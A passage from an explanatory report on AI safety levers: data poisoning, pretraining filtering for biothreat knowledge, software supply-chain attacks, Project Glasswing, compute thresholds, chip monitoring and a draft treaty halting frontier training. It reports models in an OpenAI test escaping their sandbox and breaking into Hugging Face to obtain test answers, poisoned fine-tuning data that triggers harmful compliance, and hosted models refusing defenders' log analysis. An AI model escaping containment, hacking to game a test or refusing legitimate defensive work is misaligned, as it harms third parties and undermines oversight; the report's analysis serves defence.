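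The developers' shared exposure is more serious. In March 2026 Mercor, whose customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach linked to the compromised release of LiteLLM, a free library. The breach put several competitors' secrets at risk, and Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. But Mercor, unlike the library's maintainers, has contracts with its customers and knows who they are, so each developer can demand better security or leave without waiting for the others.

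An intruder could also alter the examples. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had let anyone with the link read thousands of pages of project documents and edit some of them. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In that test, the trigger made a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. They note that there is less research on how hard such an attack would be in practice than on how hard it is to poison the web. Hu and colleagues assumed that developers' private fine-tuning data was clean, so an attacker inside a supplier might do more damage than their experiment suggests.

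### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also keep a model from learning something dangerous by controlling its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on a full data set and others on one without documents containing two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents, including harmless ones, because the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

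The filtered models knew much less about the subject. On one test that did not let them compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense, but warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. A model doesn't need specialised knowledge to be abusive, and removing abusive text from its training data does not reliably prevent abusive behaviour.

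The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is a large improvement, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of that length costs only about $50 in rented chips.

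Finding suitable text may be harder than paying for the chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though these were fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. An attacker who already has the right text may not need to fine-tune. When the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models were able to use it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

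Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Removing individual tokens made their largest model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents made it only as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better as the models grew. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained a model of one billion weights actively against medical text. Restoring its performance took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

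Researchers disagree about whether missing knowledge explains the resistance. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that a preparatory change that took little compute could erase most of the filtered model's advantage. A developer therefore can't assume that a filtered model will be slow to retrain, although the attacks lasted only 293 steps and don't settle how the models would compare over 10,000.

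Each developer decides for itself what to filter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data from a new model's training set, and leaves to future work filters for specific harms. Someone looking for help with a weapon can choose whichever capable open-weight model has the weakest filter.

### Restricting data on pathogens

Filtering is less effective when attackers can get the missing data, and much of it is public. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, assembled its data from public databases and left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Researchers, including two who had worked on Evo 2, later fine-tuned it on some of the missing genomes, which made it better at predicting the sequences of viruses that infect humans. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to three billion weights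 without viral proteins. These models were worse at tasks involving viruses and about as good at others, though the loss was large for one family of viruses and negligible for some. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance for at most about $80 of chip time.

Developers also have to guess what to leave out. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jaspreet Pannu says that they have no expert-backed guidance on which data is dangerous. She and other researchers propose a common scale in Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what a model could learn from the data:

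| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
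| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific project |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who pass further screening |

For the top two levels, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but training large AI models would need much more computing power.

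Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, rather than leave this permanently to the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the research it would have to police. Unlike many American biosafety policies, the rules would also cover private laboratories. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, local committees would review the classifications, and the board could examine the most worrying experiments itself. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal.

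The board would control only new data, which makes the plan more practical because laboratories can still withhold results they have not published, and few laboratories can do the most sensitive experiments. But the plan depends on the unproven assumption that models need these results to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will survive and spread from genetic sequences alone. If sequences are enough, restricting new experimental results will do much less good, because so many sequences are already public.

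Restrictions could also slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the scale would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak, but scientists most need to share data before anyone knows how significant an outbreak will be. The board could reduce this problem by exempting any newly discovered human infection until it could review it.

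The United States could impose these rules on its own laboratories without a treaty. Bloomfield and colleagues say that every country with significant biological laboratories would eventually have to adopt similar ones. They expect countries to cooperate because none would gain from the spread of such abilities. Until countries cooperate, a laboratory abroad could run a similar experiment and publish the results, and anyone, including American developers, could download them.

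## Open-source software and the sites that distribute it

Developers that guard their weights and compete for chips still build on many of the same free software libraries. Anyone can copy these libraries, so no government can ration them, but each has a few maintainers who decide what goes into the next version. One change by a maintainer can protect or expose millions of computers.

### The libraries and the sites that deliver them

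Besides PyTorch and vLLM, many developers use Transformers, a Hugging Face library of ready-made code for many kinds of model. All three rely on general-purpose packages such as NumPy, which handles large tables of numbers. Developers mostly download these packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a site run by the non-profit Python Software Foundation. They share source code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and models on Hugging Face.

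Download counts are high, partly because companies' automated systems reinstall libraries every time they build or test a program. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts installations of LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised early in 2026, at 15 to 20 million a week. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) counted more than 2.1 billion downloads a month from Hugging Face pages that included models in an older file format, often alongside a newer one.

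Far fewer people maintain this software and the sites that distribute it. Safetensors, now the default file format for models on Hugging Face, has two core maintainers, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. When attackers hit LiteLLM, two security specialists at the Python Software Foundation worked with LiteLLM's maintainers on the response.

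### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools in almost every Linux system. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a back door that could have let whoever controlled it take over computers remotely.

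Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by accident. He noticed that logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, looked for the cause and published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the back door had reached mainly test editions of Linux, not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Collin had the authority to refuse the changes, but he had little spare time and no obvious reason to suspect a colleague who had helped for two years. Any of the thousands of companies that relied on XZ could have paid for a second reviewer. One careful reviewer might have protected them all, so each company could leave the expense to somebody else.

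### The LiteLLM compromise

On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, using a key they had obtained by compromising Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's release system. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the same group had been using stolen passwords and keys to move from one project to the next since late February.

This discovery also depended partly on luck. The security company Trend Micro says a mistake in the malware made it start endless copies of itself and crash the computer, and thinks nobody would have noticed the malware otherwise. Callum McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm his finding, then reported the malware to PyPI (Willison, 2026).

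PyPI received the first report 79 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 72 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure of two and a half hours is more reliable because PyPI ran the server and has the more detailed timeline.

People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions about 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 1,700 installations a minute, the total for that period would have been about 260,000, so a little under half fetched the newest version. The others were safe because their users had pinned the library, which means telling the installer to use a particular earlier version. The number of victims is unknown, since one company's system may have downloaded the package many times.

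Several groups could have prevented or limited the attack. Better security at Trivy or LiteLLM would have protected every user. PyPI could limit the damage only after somebody had noticed the attack. Each user could pin the library's version without anyone's help, but this protected only that user.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its internal systems. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. The test environment was supposed to let them only install software packages, but they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet.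 They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also reached some internal data sets and access keys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or data sets, and it checked that its published software was clean. If the agents had altered a popular model, the incident could have become a much larger version of the LiteLLM attack.

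The damage went beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI's models also used four accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that the technology company Modal Labs was affected.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team found unusual activity on its side. But OpenAI had known since late May that models in testing were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue.

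OpenAI could have stopped the test without anyone else's agreement. CyberScoop reports that it has since restricted network access during tests and promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem, with an automatic pause if nobody resolves it. These changes protect other companies only from OpenAI's models. Hugging Face is reachable over the internet, so every developer that tests models with similar abilities has to contain them equally well.

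Hugging Face's investigation also provides some support for the companies that signed the open letter on open weights. Hugging Face first asked hosted commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking, so it ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and OpenAI later gave it access to models for defensive work. Hosted models can therefore help defenders too, if the developer has approved those defenders before an attack starts.

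### How a changed default reaches everyone

Besides responding to attacks, maintainers can choose safer default settings. Most people never change a program's defaults, so safer ones can protect users without the maintainer having to persuade them.

A file of model weights, for example, needs to hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. But pickle, the older format that PyTorch used, can also hold instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file. Researchers have found model files on Hugging Face that used this to steal passwords and other keys. Specialists had warned about pickle since 2011, but their warnings could help only the people who read them and changed what they did.

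Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a format that cannot carry such instructions. It also offered a tool that automatically converted existing models. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of adoptions up to that point had come through this tool. If Hugging Face had only asked authors to convert their own models, adoption would probably have been much slower.

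In late 2022, PyTorch added a file loader that accepts only a short list of approved operations, but users had to turn it on. About two years later, in version 2.6, the maintainers made it the default. Suppose a library has a million users. If 5% turn on a protection after a warning, 50,000 are safer. If the maintainers instead make it the default, 80% of users update, and a tenth of those switch the protection off, 720,000 are safer. These numbers are invented, but changing the default keeps a large advantage unless most users refuse to update.

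Old files are harder to get rid of. The same study of safetensors found that 98.7% of converted repositories, or project pages, also kept their old PyTorch files. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face still contained pickle files. They also checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and in 15.4% of them PyTorch's safer loader would have refused at least one model, usually because the model needed a harmless operation that was not on the loader's list of allowed operations.

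Other maintainers can also undo a safer default. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the safer loader off so that their models would still open, which removed the protection for flair's users. Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader that analyses each library's code to identify which operations its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and opened 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. That is an improvement, but many people will be tempted to turn off a tool that rejects a fifth of harmless files.

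Automatic updates deliver a malicious release as efficiently as they deliver a safer default. PyPI therefore suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. A cooldown of that length would have protected users from the malicious LiteLLM releases, which PyPI blocked within hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a tool that lets them through.

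A cooldown depends on somebody examining new releases during the wait. If every user had waited three days, no user's computer would have crashed on the first day, and PyPI would have had to rely on the researchers who scan new packages. When PyPI published its advice, users had to enable cooldowns themselves. The maintainers of the main installers could protect far more people by making a short cooldown the default.

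### What a hosting site can take down

PyPI, GitHub and Hugging Face are small chokepoints. Each can remove a file from its own site within minutes and set conditions for publishing there. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required every publisher to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. No one could have negotiated that separately with hundreds of thousands of maintainers. The rule did not stop the LiteLLM attackers, because they had a publishing key that worked without a login. PyPI now urges projects to use keys that expire quickly, and LiteLLM has adopted them.

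All three sites are subject to American law. In 2019 GitHub blocked users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from private projects to comply with US sanctions, although they could still use public ones. The United States could order similar restrictions on AI software or models, but a user who loses access to one site can look for a copy on another. Alibaba's ModelScope, for example, hosts many open-weight models in China. Many companies also keep local copies of packages and models, which may remain after the original site deletes them.

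Removal works much better against malware than against a dangerous model. Once people know that a version of LiteLLM steals passwords, hardly anyone wants it, so users and mirror operators have good reason to delete their copies. But a model that is unusually good at hacking remains attractive after Hugging Face removes it. Its users can upload it elsewhere under another name, and the people most likely to misuse it have the strongest reason to keep it.

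### Who pays for maintenance

Pooled funds are one remedy for free-riding on shared libraries. Large technology companies support one such fund, Alpha-Omega, which works with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega pays the two specialists who dealt with the LiteLLM attack. Its *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025) announced security audits of PyTorch, LangChain (a library for building AI applications) and several common packages, with quicker reviews of more than 20 other projects. Alpha-Omega says that an audit of vLLM it funded finished in October 2026.

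Governments can also pay for open-source maintenance directly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects by the end of 2024. Both kinds of fund can work without every beneficiary joining. But an audit covers a library at one moment, so somebody still has to review the next release.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell products containing software in the EU to check the open-source components they use and fix security flaws for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. A company that finds a flaw in a component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. From September 11, 2026, the act requires companies to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours. Most other duties start on December 11, 2027.

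Volunteers who give software away without making a business of it are exempt, and the foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. This division is sensible, since a fine would probably have made Collin give up XZ. The EU can also apply the act to foreign companies that want to sell in its market, without their governments' consent. But the act doesn't require companies to pay maintainers, and it could add to maintainers' work if many companies report flaws and few send fixes. Because it applies to products on the market, it also mostly leaves out software that an AI developer uses only on its own servers.

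### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic used its control over one model, Mythos Preview, to repair software that it did not control. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access to the model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a previous Claude model. Another flaw, since fixed, was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It could have let an attacker set up a convincing imitation of a bank's website.

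Volunteers' projects have gone more slowly. The figures for May come from a post on the security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and those for November from a dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026):

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have been fixed | 97 | 629 |
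| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 remaining reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic doesn't learn of every fix and some of the reports it sent without outside review may be wrong. But Anthropic also had about 30,000 more possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed, and a fix protects only users who install it.

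Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, partly because they did not have to wait for a volunteer. Using a publicly available Claude model, they fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Glasswing but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Models can help write fixes as well as find flaws, but maintainers still have to check each fix, so a larger share of the money could usefully have paid for their time.

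It is also unclear how much of the gain came from Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but weaker evidence of an advance in finding new ones. Spending on the search rose sharply at the same time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which would still save maintainers considerable work.

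In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was suspicious of how few flaws had been fixed and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them until a fix is available, but this makes its claims hard to check. Anthropic has since published some details, and the security company VulnCheck found that they included several flaws that maintainers seem to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. One of these, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had already been found by another firm, AISLE.

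Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objected that a private company was deciding alone which critical systems to defend first, while the people who depend on the other systems had no say. Deciding alone also let Anthropic act quickly. An international body might have chosen more fairly, but none had access to the model, and setting one up could have taken the few months before other developers caught up.

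## Compute thresholds, chip monitoring and an international halt

Anthropic could start Project Glasswing by itself, and a ban on exporting chipmaking machines requires only a few governments to agree. A worldwide limit on AI training would need far broader agreement, because a single country that kept training could build the model the others had agreed not to build. So far, governments have set compute thresholds only for developers under their jurisdiction. AI chips have some of the parts that inspectors would need.

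### Training thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Gomes adds that European Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

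California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

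None of these laws forbids a large training run, and they have little hold over a developer that earns nothing in the places that passed them. The EU can fine a foreign company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in Europe has little to lose. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check those figures.

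A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two opposite ways. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, so the threshold catches more models each year, including some that are no longer unusual. Meanwhile, better methods produce strong models that stay below it. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses. Kimi K2, the open-weight model from Moonshot, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for any one token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens:

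6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a third of the EU threshold and 3% of California's. The European Commission can still classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but only after someone has tested it. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. This would exempt many ordinary models, but testing would have to identify more capable ones.

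### What AI chips can already report

An independent check on training compute could come from the chips themselves. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use:

| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, visits to data centres |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software that checks where a chip is, a register of chips |
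| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Tamper-resistant counters, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have said.

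Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, already has some features that monitoring could use. It counts its own operations and checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the hardware and software it is running. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, so a regulator could put little trust in them if the chip's owner did not cooperate. The H100's secure mode also did not cover jobs that use several chips together, which include all frontier training. Nvidia planned to add this in a later generation.

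Location checks are closer to use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, because light would need 30 milliseconds to go there and back. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

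Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system for checking chip locations would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act could make location checks compulsory for exported chips.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A second processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data passing in and out. It could count operations, keep a signed record of a training run, or block computation beyond a set limit. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys. An alternative design would spread thousands of small locks across the chip. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.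 Nobody had manufactured either design when Ansari wrote.

Ansari argues that such modules do not have to be tamper-proof. For a company, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government has better laboratories, so the aim there would be to make tampering leave traces that an inspector could find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works in a similar way.

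By an estimate Ansari cites, developing the modules would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take another four years. If work had begun in April 2026, the modules would be in wide use between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari expects that by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one, chip manufacturing will be too dispersed for governments to impose the modules.

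Chips already sold would still lack the module. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had a module, chips without one would still provide half of all compute after a year and 6% after four. That 6% would include every AI chip in the world today that was still working.

### Who would hold the off-switch?

Some designs would require each chip to renew a digital licence regularly. In one version, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal speed. Whoever issued the licences could stop a forbidden training run anywhere in the world, but could also cripple the computer systems of any hospital, bank or ministry that depended on the same kind of chip.

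Many countries would refuse to buy chips with a remote off-switch, and allies have reason to worry as well as rivals. The United States already argues with the Netherlands over who decides what ASML may sell, and an off-switch would give Washington power over Dutch data centres too. By comparison, the IAEA inspects only with its members' consent and cannot turn off a reactor. A remote switch would also give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

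Supporters reply that several governments could share control, with each licence needing approval from all of them or from a majority. The choice between these rules matters a great deal. Suppose five governments issue approvals and each one's system independently fails on 1% of days:

| Who must approve | Days on which chips lose their licences | Governments needed to cut everyone off |
|---|---|---|
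| One government | 1% | 1 |
| All five | 4.9% | 1 |
| Any three of the five | 0.001% | 3 |

If all five governments had to approve, any one of them could stop the world's chips by refusing or by accident. A majority rule would avoid both problems, but it would not reassure a country that expected three of the others to act against it. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design.

Shared control also doesn't protect against a fault in the module itself. If every AI chip contained the same module, a single design error could affect all of them, and engineers can't update a circuit as they can software. A module that only reports would be safer, because a fault in it would mislead inspectors without stopping anyone's work. It would still depend on a government willing to act on the reports.

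### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

If several governments agreed to stop building more powerful models, they could use such reports. Scher and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. They offer the draft as an illustration for governments that come to share their view of the danger, and expect that in practice its contents would be split across several agreements. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) summarises the draft's main provisions. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

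| Provision | What each country would do | What inspectors could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Ban training runs above a set amount of compute | Records of how data centres use their chips |
| Consolidation | Move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres | Buildings, power supplies and sales records |
| Chip monitoring | Show that nobody is using the chips for banned training | The chips, and any sign of tampering |
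| Production tracking | Send new chips only to monitored data centres | A small number of factories |
| Research limits | Restrict work that raises general abilities or would undermine the training limit | Researchers, through regular interviews |
| Mutual verification | Let other countries check all of this | Possibly military sites too |

People could keep using existing models, so they would give up much less under the halt. If chip monitoring proved unreliable, countries could instead switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm it, but then people could no longer use existing models either.

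Applying the five questions for a safety lever shows how demanding this is. The United States and China would have to comply first. Gomes cites figures from 2025 that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power in the United States and 15% in China. Even the remaining tenth could support large training runs. If the world had only five million chips as fast as an H100, a tenth of them would be 500,000, about eight times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need. Barnett expects each of the two powers to bring in its allies, but this will become harder if more countries develop AI or stop siding with either power.

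No authority can bind governments to a treaty the way each government can bind the companies on its own soil. Barnett says the threat of consequences would have to be credible and might in extreme cases include military force. He thinks leaders frightened enough to restrain their own developers would probably enforce the treaty against others. That is plausible at the start, but their fear may fade after several uneventful years, when cheating would also be most tempting.

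Some violations would be reversible, since inspectors who found a forbidden training run before it finished could have it stopped. But nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a finished model has been deleted, and a few chips are enough to run one. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters as well, which is why Barnett wants the ban to apply before anyone trains a dangerous model.

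### Missiles and germs

The remaining questions are whether anyone can see a violation and whether the violator would gain from it. They help explain why one arms-control treaty worked and another failed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Satellites could count silos and submarines, and inspectors visited bases to check the rest. With thousands of weapons on each side, a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Both sides met the limits by the end of 2001.

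The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. A laboratory that makes such weapons can be small and look much like a vaccine laboratory. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

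Barnett cites START as evidence that rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections. The comparison works well for large data centres and chip factories, which are few and hard to hide, but badly for research and copies of weights, which are easy to hide, as germs are. The number of people who can advance frontier AI is still fairly small, so a rival might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Tracking researchers would help less once AI systems could do the research.

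The incentive to cheat is also stronger than it was for missiles. If superintelligence is as powerful as the treaty's supporters believe, one secret model could matter more than a hundred hidden warheads. The supporters also think such a model could destroy the country that built it, which would give each side a reason to keep the treaty. But a government that believes in the power of superintelligence and doubts this danger would have a strong reason to cheat.

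### How quickly a training limit wears out

Even if every country complied, a fixed limit would protect them for only so long. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is log 10 ÷ log g years:

| Fall in the compute needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
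|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 years | 6.7 months |
| Hundredfold | 4.2 years | 13.5 months |
| Thousandfold | 6.3 years | 20 months |

The same trend shrinks the clusters that a treaty could safely exempt. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so 100 of them do about 1.3 × 10^24. Suppose a treaty exempts clusters of up to 100 chips because they would need just over a year to train a dangerous model. To keep the same margin a year later, the limit would have to fall to 33 chips at the slow rate, or to one or two at the fast rate. Even at the slow rate, the limit would fall to about one chip after four years. Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

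These estimates come from years in which companies competed to improve their methods. The treaty's limits on research should slow progress, and Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would need some such limits. But the estimates differ by a factor of 20, so negotiators could not know whether to review the threshold every two years or every six months.

Distributed training would also weaken the limit. Large training runs have needed fast links between chips. Newer methods exchange much less data, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training. If they do, a treaty would have to cover smaller clusters, perhaps by limiting their memory. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller calls AI compute "just distributed computing"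 and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His view seems too strong while frontier training still needs huge data centres, but it becomes more convincing as distributed methods improve.

Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that does much more work per answer. Neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one counts this extra work, which has to be repeated for every answer. Barnett points out that if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters, those clusters would already be monitored under a treaty. An ordinary developer's inference is fairly easy to oversee, since cloud firms and model companies already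 keep records of it. But Ansari rates none of the 20 methods in *Beyond Training* as adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president.

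Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks on AI (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). At a summit in Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and scheduled an exchange for November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and, separately, on better crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

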